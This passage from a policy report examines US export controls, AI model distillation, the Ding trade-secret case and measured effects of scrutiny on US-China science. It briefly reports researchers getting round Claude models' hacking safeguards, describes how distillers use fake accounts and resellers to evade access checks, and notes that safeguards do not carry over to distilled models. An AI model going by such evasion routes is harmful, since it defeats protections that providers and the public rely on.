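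Under § 744.11, sending a listed organisation the items named in its entry requires a licence. For Zhipu and the academy, those items are everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 technology that could otherwise go to China without a licence. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. An American laboratory needs a licence to sell Zhipu a chip or email it unpublished source code.

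The listing restricts only what the regulations cover. Scientists at the academy can read American papers, and Americans can write papers with them as long as the material they exchange falls under the publication or research exclusions. Americans can also download Zhipu's openly released models and test them for dangerous behaviour, since this sends nothing controlled to China. Export law allows all of this, but a federal research grant may come with a stricter condition, because funders use the Entity List for their own bans.

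Universities don't all read the exclusions this way. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* tells research administrators that the fundamental research exclusion does not cover "research collaborations with listed prohibited or debarred parties". For the Entity List, that is hard to reconcile with § 734.8, because the listing restricts items subject to the regulations and the exclusion removes them from the regulations. It makes more sense for parties under Treasury sanctions, which rest on different laws and restrict services as well as goods. A university may still prefer to apply one cautious rule to all listed parties rather than work out which list applies.

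Zhipu's listing makes it legally riskier to warn the company privately about a dangerous model than to publish the warning, even though the private warning is usually more responsible. If an American team finds that one of Zhipu's models will help users make a pathogen, the team can post the details online without a licence, where anyone, including Zhipu, can read them. If it tells Zhipu privately and doesn't intend to publish, it may be sending unpublished technology to a listed organisation.

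### Controls on model weights

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the first export control written for AI model weights. It was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. The control covered "closed-weight" models (JD Supra, 2025), meaning those whose developers have not published the weights. It applied only to models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each running continuously at 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to perform that many.

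BIS left openly published weights out of the control, in line with the treatment of other published information. The control therefore protected developers' secrets but did not discourage them from publishing their weights. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), the lawyer Joe Khawam points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at other points. Requiring a licence to publish weights might also conflict with the First Amendment. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

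Exporters were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Shortly before then, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation". The entry for weights, 4E091, stayed in the regulations until BIS removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS did not replace it.

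Private weights can still need a licence if they are going to a listed organisation or a military-intelligence user. BIS can also send a single company an unpublished "is-informed" letter requiring a licence for certain dealings, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). BIS had used these letters fairly often to stop chip companies from supplying particular Chinese customers.

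On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could access two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Officials were reacting to a report that researchers had got round the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. The order covered foreigners working for Anthropic in the United States, in effect treating their use of the models as a deemed export. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June the department lifted the order for both models.

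The letter raised two legal questions that its withdrawal did not settle. The first is whether a model is "technology". Mayer Brown points out that technology has to be necessary for making or using some other item, and the letter did not identify one. A government lawyer could answer that a model that writes working attack code supplies information needed to develop software, although that argument might apply to a great many programs. The second question arises because the letter treated the model itself as the controlled item, whereas the 2025 rule had covered only the weights.

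The other question is whether using a model over the internet is an export when the user never receives the weights or the code. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. In the final letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required". He did not concede that the department had lacked the power to require one, so it could claim the same power over another model.

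### Renting chips from abroad

The chip controls had a gap that also came from the idea that remote use is not an export. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even at a site in another country. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this still applied. But a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could rent time on them in someone else's data centre. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to BIS's 2009 advice that the regulations did not cover cloud computing.

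The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows the gap by attaching the licence requirement to the chips, without declaring that renting is an export. Under the new § 744.24, a supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant" amount of computing power to certain customers. These are organisations headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that already has the chips needs a licence before it starts providing that much computing power to such customers. Those already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

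The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip released in 2022, scores roughly 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Running continuously at 16-bit precision, 760 H100s would need more than four years to perform the 10^26 operations in the old rule on weights. The new limit applies to clusters much smaller than those that train leading models. The rule adds together the capacity of linked sites, so operators can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between them.

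The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the rule aims to stop companies from countries of concern from using American chips to train advanced models. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, but its summary mentions no exemption for safety research. Testing an existing model usually takes far fewer than 760 chips, so the rule should allow most joint safety experiments. A Chinese partner could have more trouble training a large model to study how dangerous behaviour develops.

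The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will decide applications case by case. It also extended licensing to chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments. In January 2026, however, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of refusal for licences to sell China the Nvidia H200, a more capable chip than the H100, and provided for case-by-case review of those applications too.

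The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of the November rule's statements about data centres that served Chinese customers before the rule "significant but contestable". If BIS maintains that some of those arrangements were already illegal, companies that relied on its published advice will have a strong complaint.

### Five acts under current law

The table shows how these rules apply to things an American AI safety researcher might want to do, assuming no contract, grant condition or classification adds another limit.

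| Act | Likely position | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Posting a safety paper online | No licence, whoever reads it (§ 734.7) | The post includes controlled encryption software |
| Sending an unpublished test suite to researchers in China | No licence if they are doing fundamental research and the authors intend to publish the suite. Otherwise probably EAR99, so usually no licence. | The authors mean to keep it secret and the recipient is on the Entity List |
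| Letting a Chinese national in a US laboratory read private source code | A deemed export (§ 734.13), but one that needs a licence only if the code is controlled for China | The code reveals controlled technology, for example for designing advanced chips |
| Sending private model weights to China | No licence requirement specific to weights since November 2026 | The recipient is listed or works for military intelligence, or BIS has sent the developer a letter |
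| Answering technical questions at a closed workshop | No licence for answers that repeat published information | The answer reveals controlled technology, or gives unpublished technology to a listed organisation |

A separate rule, § 744.6, bars Americans from supporting Chinese military-intelligence work or the development of weapons of mass destruction, even when the information they provide is not controlled. It would rarely affect a safety researcher who knows the partner's identity.

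The test suite is the hardest of these cases for safety work. Researchers often keep the questions secret because developers could otherwise train a model to pass them. Secrecy makes the results more trustworthy, but it also prevents the researchers from relying on the publication exclusion. If they published their method and held back the questions, the questions would still be subject to the regulations. This will seldom matter for an unlisted Chinese university, which can usually receive EAR99 material without a licence. To share the questions with Zhipu or the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the researchers would probably need a licence, and BIS would review the application under a presumption of denial.

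Speech at an open conference is safe because anyone interested can attend. Invitation-only workshops lack that protection, although speakers can still safely discuss published work. But the useful questions at these workshops are often about what a paper left out, such as how the team got an experiment to work. The speaker then has to decide within seconds whether the answer would disclose unpublished technology and whether anyone in the room works for a listed organisation.

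### How journals and conferences went beyond the law

In May 2019, days after the Commerce Department put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on the Entity List, the IEEE barred Huawei employees from reviewing and editing papers for its journals. The IEEE is an engineering society based in New York that publishes much of the research in computing and electronics. It was apparently worried that sending a reviewer an unpublished manuscript might count as an export. Chinese scientists protested, and one of the main Chinese computing associations cut ties with part of the society. The IEEE lifted the restriction within a week, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. Under § 734.7, manuscripts sent to foreign reviewers were already exempt from export controls.

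NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, made a bigger mistake in 2026. On 23 March its organisers told authors in a handbook that the conference could not provide "services", including peer review, to institutions under US sanctions. The handbook linked to a government search tool whose results included companies on the Entity List, according to *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* (2026). Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC were among those that appeared to be shut out, The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* reported.

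The organisers apologised on 27 March. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a misunderstanding between its foundation and its lawyers and admitted that the tool covered "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than the conference had to follow. The corrected rule, NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, applies only to Specially Designated Nationals (people and organisations with whom the Treasury bans almost all dealings) and to anyone the organisers reasonably believe is affiliated with one. The conference said that the policy matched those of the IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery. The corrected text still mistakenly places the Treasury's sanctions office in the State Department, which suggests that the organisers had little expertise in sanctions law.

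Even the narrower rule excludes a fair number of Chinese institutions. Yicai Global's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* counts about 873 Chinese entities on the Treasury's list. The rule may also be stricter than the law requires. In 2004, after a dispute over papers from Iran, the Treasury told the IEEE that peer review and ordinary copy-editing did not need a licence. But that ruling concerned countries under embargo, not individually sanctioned bodies, so a cautious lawyer could decline to rely on it.

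Organisers have an incentive to be cautious. A wilful breach of export law can bring 20 years in prison, and BIS can impose civil penalties for an honest mistake, while an organiser who wrongly turns away a Chinese author risks only complaints. "Everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side," a computer science professor at an American public university said in The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

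In the NeurIPS case, however, the complaints came from an important group of contributors. The year before, Tsinghua University had overtaken Google as the conference's largest source of papers. The China Association for Science and Technology, the country's main federation of scientific societies, withdrew funding for scientists who wanted to attend and said it would not count NeurIPS 2026 papers when assessing their work. The Wire China reported in April that the federation had kept that position after the apology, and that some Chinese researchers had decided not to submit papers for fear of harming their careers at home.

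## Theft and copying of AI technology, and how AI companies responded

Visa bans, funding rules and export controls can protect AI technology only if they cover the ways it reaches China. The five main channels are employees who take files, computer intrusion, distillation (training one model on another's outputs), hiring, and open research, and each yields something different.

| Channel | What it can yield | What usually stays behind |
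|---|---|---|
| Insiders | Internal documents, code, chip designs, possibly model weights | The colleagues who know how to use them |
| Computer intrusion | The same files, if the intruder reaches the right system | The same colleagues |
| Distillation | Some of a model's abilities | Its weights, training code and safeguards |
| Hiring | Experience, including knowledge of which ideas failed | Documents and code, if the person leaves honestly |
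| Open research | Published methods, and trained students | Whatever the authors keep private |

### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. According to the indictment, he pasted material into a note-taking program on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. The files described the chips and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models. Some of the chip designs were meant to reduce Google's reliance on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

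While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that he told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Late in 2023 he applied to a talent programme run by the Shanghai government, writing that he planned to help China achieve internationally competitive computing power. In December, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

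Agents arrested Ding in March 2024 on four counts of trade-secret theft (Tucker, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*, 2024). Prosecutors later expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. At the trial in January 2026, the defence argued that the documents were not trade secrets and that prosecutors were treating Google's staff rules as criminal law (Bloomberg Government, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, 2026). Ding's lawyer also told the jury that Ding had never used, shared or tried to sell the files. The jury convicted him on all 14 counts.

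In August Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the seven theft convictions but threw out the seven for espionage, because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria saw no indication that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that Ding meant to give secrets to officials. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) point out in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that the timing also hurt the prosecution, because Ding had finished uploading the files months before he applied to the talent programme.

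On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. Another insider, Chenguang Gong, received 46 months in prison for stealing trade secrets after transferring more than 3,600 files from a Los Angeles-area company that worked on missile detection (U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California).

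The government then turned to sanctions, which it can impose without a jury trial. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Shanghai Zhisuan, the Beijing start-up investor MiraclePlus and three partnerships connected to MiraclePlus. Americans may no longer make significant investments in any of the five. In July the Justice Department had dropped a case it had pursued since 2011 against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned group. The law firm Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* observes that criminal court is often the hardest place to get a result against foreign competitors.

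Ding's case is good evidence that one employee can take very valuable AI technology, but weak evidence that the Chinese state directed the theft. The theft did not involve a visiting scholar, a joint paper or a university laboratory.

### How distillation works

People outside an AI company can copy its model's abilities through distillation. A developer sends a large set of prompts to a strong model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to produce similar answers. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts, and the developer can use the grades as rewards in further training. Answers that spell out the teacher's reasoning are especially useful because the student can learn how to work through a problem as well as the solution.

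Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about developers who distil a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of use, often through fake accounts.

A student model can become much better at programming by training on a teacher model's solutions, but its developer doesn't get the teacher's weights, its training code, or chip designs like those Ding took. The developer still needs a reasonably capable model to start with and enough chips to train it. A student that only imitates its teacher is unlikely to surpass it, although the developer can add its own training.

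A model trained on another model's answers, a process called distillation, can gain abilities beyond the subjects those answers cover. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own research, distilled models could help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about either, and that the original model's safeguards did not transfer. The loss of safeguards is plausible, since a model learns from the examples it gets and a developer seeking coding skill has little reason to collect refusals. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so independent tests would carry more weight.

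### The accusation of September 2026

Just Security traces American companies' complaints about distillation to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month.

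On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI endorsed the charge in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu's brand name outside China) of copying from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than government direction. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development work, and said DeepSeek's famously low training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of the copied data.

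The advisory lists the American models that each company allegedly used, but at least one detail looks wrong. It says DeepSeek copied about a dozen models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. DeepSeek kept updating V3, so the agencies may have confused the dates rather than invented the copying.

Anthropic's September report gives more specific figures for exchanges it attributes to particular companies:

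| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The report also says that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors and that MiniMax secretly ran its own reseller of American models. Anthropic bases its attributions of the campaigns on account and network records that outsiders cannot inspect. It described some of the links in February, saying that data from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

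According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also quietly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude while they were copying it. If so, they gave an American company sensitive Chinese information. One request reportedly contained surveillance footage from a user Anthropic believes was linked to the Chinese military, and others contained internal documents of a Chinese technology company.

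Beijing denied the accusation the next day. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance" (Chan 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless, said developers everywhere use distillation, and promised countermeasures if Washington used the charge as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry had also said in July that many American companies distil Chinese models. That comparison is weak where the Chinese developer has published its model under a licence that allows distillation. Distillation is common, as the US advisory accepts, but this does not answer the charge about fake accounts.

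Chen and Li objected in the state newspaper Global Times that the advisory offered no evidence. Anthropic's counts provide some evidence and make large-scale copying hard to dismiss, but they don't establish that copying is the core of Chinese AI development. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither disclosure measures how much China's AI sector relies on copying. A company that collects 151 million answers must think they are useful, but the number doesn't show how good its model would have been without them.

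### Intrusion, hiring and open research

Computer intrusion could do the most damage, because someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without having to train it. Intrusions are also hard to count, since a company may not notice one or may decide not to announce it. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had read internal OpenAI discussions about the company's technology in 2023, but had not reached the systems where the company built its models. OpenAI told its staff but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

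Lists of thefts understate what China has learned from American science because they rarely include hiring and open research, which are mostly legal. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. Anyone in China could read the paper, and refusing visas to Chinese students would not have changed that. The paper probably helped Chinese AI far more than the files Ding took.

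The effect of personal contact is harder to judge. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), a study by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution, covers about 200 researchers behind DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had been affiliated with an American institution at some point. American training evidently helped, but DeepSeek had enough researchers trained in China that a complete ban on exchange might have slowed the company but not stopped it.

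### What the companies changed

AI companies first tried to control who could buy access. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to any company more than 50% owned by entities in China or another unsupported country. It can also require identity checks when an account appears to operate from such a country, and it bans users who fail them.

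Resellers have found ways round these limits. According to Lawfare, a national-security law site, some recruit people in poor countries to pass in-person identity checks. Their Chinese customers can pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. These customers include professors, students and hobbyists as well as AI companies, so using a reseller is weak evidence that someone was distilling a model.

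Distillation affects scientific exchange in one way, through stricter account checks. Anthropic said in February that fraudsters most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up schemes, and that it had tightened verification for all three. Genuine academics and safety researchers use the first two, so they face the stricter checks too.

The agencies' advisory recommends that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which could also affect safety researchers. Anthropic says distillation campaigns stand out because they send huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at one ability. Safety tests also send many similar prompts, though usually from one account. A researcher wrongly flagged might publish results without knowing that the model's answers had been altered.

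Internally, AI companies have mainly changed how they vet people and control access. The Financial Times reported in June 2024 that Google, OpenAI and others had stepped up screening of staff and recruits over concerns about Chinese espionage. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to model weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems storing them. The two-person rule restricts every employee equally. It might not have stopped Ding, who took documents rather than weights, but similar monitoring of bulk copying could have caught him early, whatever his nationality.

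### Chinese-born researchers

Vetting by national origin would affect a large share of the people who build American AI. MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's former research arm, estimated in its *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* that 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, compared with 37% in the United States. The estimate is based on researchers who published at the NeurIPS conference, so it may not match the workforce of any one company.

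Those researchers can suffer even if nobody accuses them of anything, because a manager who worries about a security review may leave a Chinese colleague off a sensitive project. The export order against Anthropic in June 2026 went further by covering all the company's foreign staff, regardless of their record.

Some also object to how their employers talk about China. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 and said a main reason was that Anthropic had called China an "adversarial nation". Yao stayed in American AI, but others might not. A company that drives away Chinese-born researchers may lose more knowledge to Chinese competitors than it protects, because the researchers take what they know with them.

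Eslinger (2026), in *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks*, reports that Ding accused prosecutors of improperly excluding jurors of Chinese descent from his trial. The judge rejected the claim.

### Wide caution or better company security?

Those who favour wide caution can argue that Chinese companies seem determined to copy AI models. If they will run thousands of fake accounts to copy a model, they would presumably welcome a student who could explain how it was trained. Ding's application to a talent programme also shows that Chinese state incentives can attract someone who is already stealing, even though prosecutors could not prove that he stole for the state. As companies improve their defences, university laboratories that work with them may become easier targets.

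The documented losses can also be read as a reason for companies to improve their security. Ding was a Google employee, and the distillers were customers who used Claude over the internet. Cancelling a joint paper or refusing a doctoral student's visa would not have stopped Ding or the distillers. Zhipu was already on the Entity List when, by Anthropic's account, it copied from Claude.

The second reading fits the evidence better, although theft from universities may be less visible because they monitor their systems less closely. Collectors may move to universities, which is a good reason to protect any private weights, code and chip designs that companies share with them. A university can limit who may open those files and log what they copy, while leaving the rest of the laboratory open to Chinese colleagues.

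## What the scrutiny did to science, as measured

Wide caution about Chinese researchers also does harm, which sociologists and economists have tried to measure. The four main studies cover the period of the China Initiative and the years just before it. Their data end between 2019 and early 2022, before the funding bans and visa changes of 2025 and 2026.

### Fear and departures

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022; final version in PNAS, 2023) surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Most of this group feared legal liability if they made a mistake on a form. Engineers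 and computer scientists were especially likely to want to avoid federal money.

The survey probably overstates the fear. The researchers carried it out for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Gang Chen's arrest, and people chose whether to answer. Xie and colleagues say the likely biases exaggerate the harm. Respondents also had reasons to be afraid besides the investigations. When asked why they felt unsafe, 67% cited government investigations and 65% cited anti-Asian hate and violence.

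The survey had no comparison group, but an earlier one did. In 2021, Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li found that 50.7% of Chinese scientists in the United States had considerable fear of government surveillance, compared with 11.7% of other scientists, according to *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024). A gap that large is hard to explain by who chose to answer.

Xie's team counted a departure when a scientist with a Chinese surname published first from an American address and later from a foreign one. *Reverse Brain Drain*, a summary of the published paper from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, gives 900 departures in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021, with a 75% increase after the China Initiative began. The share who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48% to 67%, which works out to about 430 people in 2010 and 1,760 in 2021.

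Much of that growth came before the initiative. In the 2022 version of the paper, the number of junior scientists returning to China was already four to five times its 2005–2010 level by 2018, and five to six times that level by 2021, except in the life sciences. A separate study, described in Physics World, counted more than 4,500 Chinese researchers returning from the United States in 2017, about twice as many as in 2010. That count is higher than Xie's partly because it covers people who started their careers in China.

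Departures sped up after 2018, but these counts cannot show how many people would have left anyway. The data also lag, because a scientist who moves is counted as having left only once a paper appears from the new address. Some of the departures recorded in 2019 must have been planned before the initiative existed.

### How difference-in-differences works

The other three studies try to estimate what would have happened without the scrutiny. They use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group exposed to an event with the change in a similar unexposed group. The difference between the two changes is the estimated effect.

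*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to NIH's investigations of foreign ties, which began in 2018. The exposed group was 35,140 American life scientists who had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014. The comparison group was 78,086 who had foreign co-authors in those years but none in China up to 2018. The table shows the average number of citations to the biomedical papers that each scientist published in a year.

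| Scientists' earlier foreign co-authors | Papers from 2015–2018 | Papers from 2019–2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some in China | 341.9 | 127.5 | −63% |
| Only in other countries | 105.8 | 44.1 | −58% |

Citations fell steeply in both groups because the later papers had had less time to be cited. The first row alone therefore greatly exaggerates the damage. If the exposed group's citations had fallen by the same proportion as the comparison group's, they would have averaged about 142.5 in the later period. They actually averaged 127.5, which is 10.5% lower. Jia's team also adjusted for differences between individual scientists and estimated the reduction at 10.1%.

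The method works only if the two groups would have changed at the same rate without the event. Researchers can't test this directly, but they can check whether the groups changed at the same rate beforehand. In these data they did, and the gap opened in 2019.

### American life scientists with Chinese co-authors

The exposed scientists published only 2.1% fewer biomedical papers than expected. The main loss was in citations to their work. Jia and colleagues could not tell whether the papers were worse or whether other scientists had become reluctant to cite them.

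The losses were widespread, and no larger at universities where the press had reported an investigation than at others. They were larger in fields that relied heavily on NIH money or on joint work with China, as one would expect if the investigations caused them. Asian and non-Asian scientists lost about the same amount overall, although Asian scientists lost more on NIH-funded papers.

Interviews with 12 scientists suggest how this happened. NIH had suspended funding to two of them for several years, and one had almost closed the laboratory. Others were never investigated but felt they had to choose between American grants and Chinese partners, because a reporting mistake could now bring intense scrutiny. Giving up the partners meant losing equipment, graduate students and sometimes a line of research.

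The two groups were different to begin with. Scientists with Chinese co-authors published about twice as many papers as the others and had more than three times as many citations. Jia's team got similar results after reweighting the data to make the groups more alike, but very successful scientists may still respond differently to a shock. The study covers only the life sciences, so its 10% figure should not be applied to AI.

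### Where students went and whom scientists cited

Flynn and colleagues covered all of science and engineering and date the start of the trouble to 2016, when hostility to China rose during the American presidential campaign. Their data end in 2019, so the pandemic can't explain their results.

One study used the CVs of 129,223 doctoral students from ORCID, a website where academics post their career histories, and inferred from names which students were ethnically Chinese. After 2016 these students became 3.5 percentage points less likely than others to enrol in an American doctoral programme. Since about 24% of all the students enrolled in one, that is a fall of roughly 15%. The drop was 5.7 points among ethnically Chinese students from the highest-ranked universities. Ethnically Chinese graduates of American universities also became 3.6 points less likely to take their first job in the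 United States.

The students who stayed away seem mostly to have gone to other English-speaking countries. Flynn and colleagues found no increase in enrolment in China, so better Chinese universities are unlikely to have been the cause. The researchers roughly estimate that 5,760 Chinese students who would otherwise have entered American doctoral programmes between 2016 and 2019 did not.

Ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States published about 8% fewer papers than matched colleagues, and 11% fewer in American journals. They were also about 10% more likely to stop publishing. The decline extended to people with no Chinese co-authors, grants or earlier Chinese address, and to people with Chinese surnames but non-Chinese first names, many of whom probably grew up in the United States. Flynn's team concludes that perceived hostility did more than formal rules to cause these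 changes. The fall in enrolment was concentrated in Republican-leaning states, which supports this conclusion.

The timing is a problem for this explanation, however, because students who started a doctorate in autumn 2016 had generally accepted their places by that spring, months before Donald Trump won the election. If the decline began with them, either campaign rhetoric put Chinese students off very quickly or something else was already doing so. The sample is self-selected too, since people choose whether to post a CV on ORCID, and those who do tend to publish more. An algorithm that guesses ethnicity from names will also misclassify some people.

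The study also found that research teams in China began citing American papers less, relative to British ones, and that the fall was largest for recent, highly influential work. American teams kept citing Chinese papers at about the same rate, except for teams with ethnically Chinese members, which cited them less.

This may explain part of Jia's result. Americans who had worked with Chinese partners probably had more readers in China than their colleagues, so they had more citations to lose when Chinese scientists turned away from American research. In that case, some of the 10% loss in citations would reflect a smaller Chinese audience rather than worse science.

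### Chinese researchers who relied on American co-authors

*Scientific Isolation* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) studied the Chinese side of these partnerships. It compared 23,662 researchers in China who had relied heavily on American co-authors and had none in Europe with 17,858 who had relied on European co-authors and had none in the United States.

After 2018 the first group's citations fell by 6% relative to the second group's, and their papers in top journals by about 9%. Their total number of papers fell by only about 1%. The researchers in the first group found new co-authors as easily as before, but the replacements had weaker records. The most-cited third of the researchers were affected most, probably because a leading scientist is hard to replace with someone equally good.

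Losing an American co-author also reduced output by more than that person's share of the work. Aghion and colleagues found that the total loss in top-journal papers was about four times what it would have been if each co-author had counted for an equal share of a paper (a quarter, for a paper with four authors). The loss was as large as if each American had been essential to the paper.

By their rough estimate, China would have published about 72,000 top-journal papers in 2021 without the scrutiny, rather than 60,000. The estimate is probably too high because it attributes the whole decline in joint papers after 2018 to American policy, although the pandemic began in 2020. Chinese output kept growing anyway, and they call the effect on the country's science modest.

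The 6% estimate is also less secure than Jia's. The two Chinese groups' pre-2018 trends were parallel only after Aghion's team adjusted for characteristics such as field and seniority. A similar study by Li and Wang (2024) found a considerably smaller effect.

Flynn's team found no significant fall in output among Chinese researchers who had mainly cited American work rather than British. This and the apparently conflicting result could both be right, because Chinese scientists can keep reading American papers whatever the state of relations, but can't easily replace American colleagues who stop working with them. Flynn's data also end in 2019, when many joint papers already under way had not yet been published.

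### What else changed in the same years

A comparison group removes the influence of anything that affects both groups equally, but not of events that mainly affected people with ties to China. Several such events occurred between 2016 and 2021.

The most obvious alternative explanation is the pandemic. China closed its borders in 2020 and kept them largely shut for almost three years, which would have hurt an American with a partner in Shanghai more than one with a partner in Paris. *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the Jia team's study, found that the effect was already significant in 2019. That is only a partial answer, because the 10% figure is an average that includes two pandemic years. Aghion's team compared two groups inside China, so Chinese lockdowns should have affected both, but disruption in American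 laboratories may have differed from disruption in European ones.

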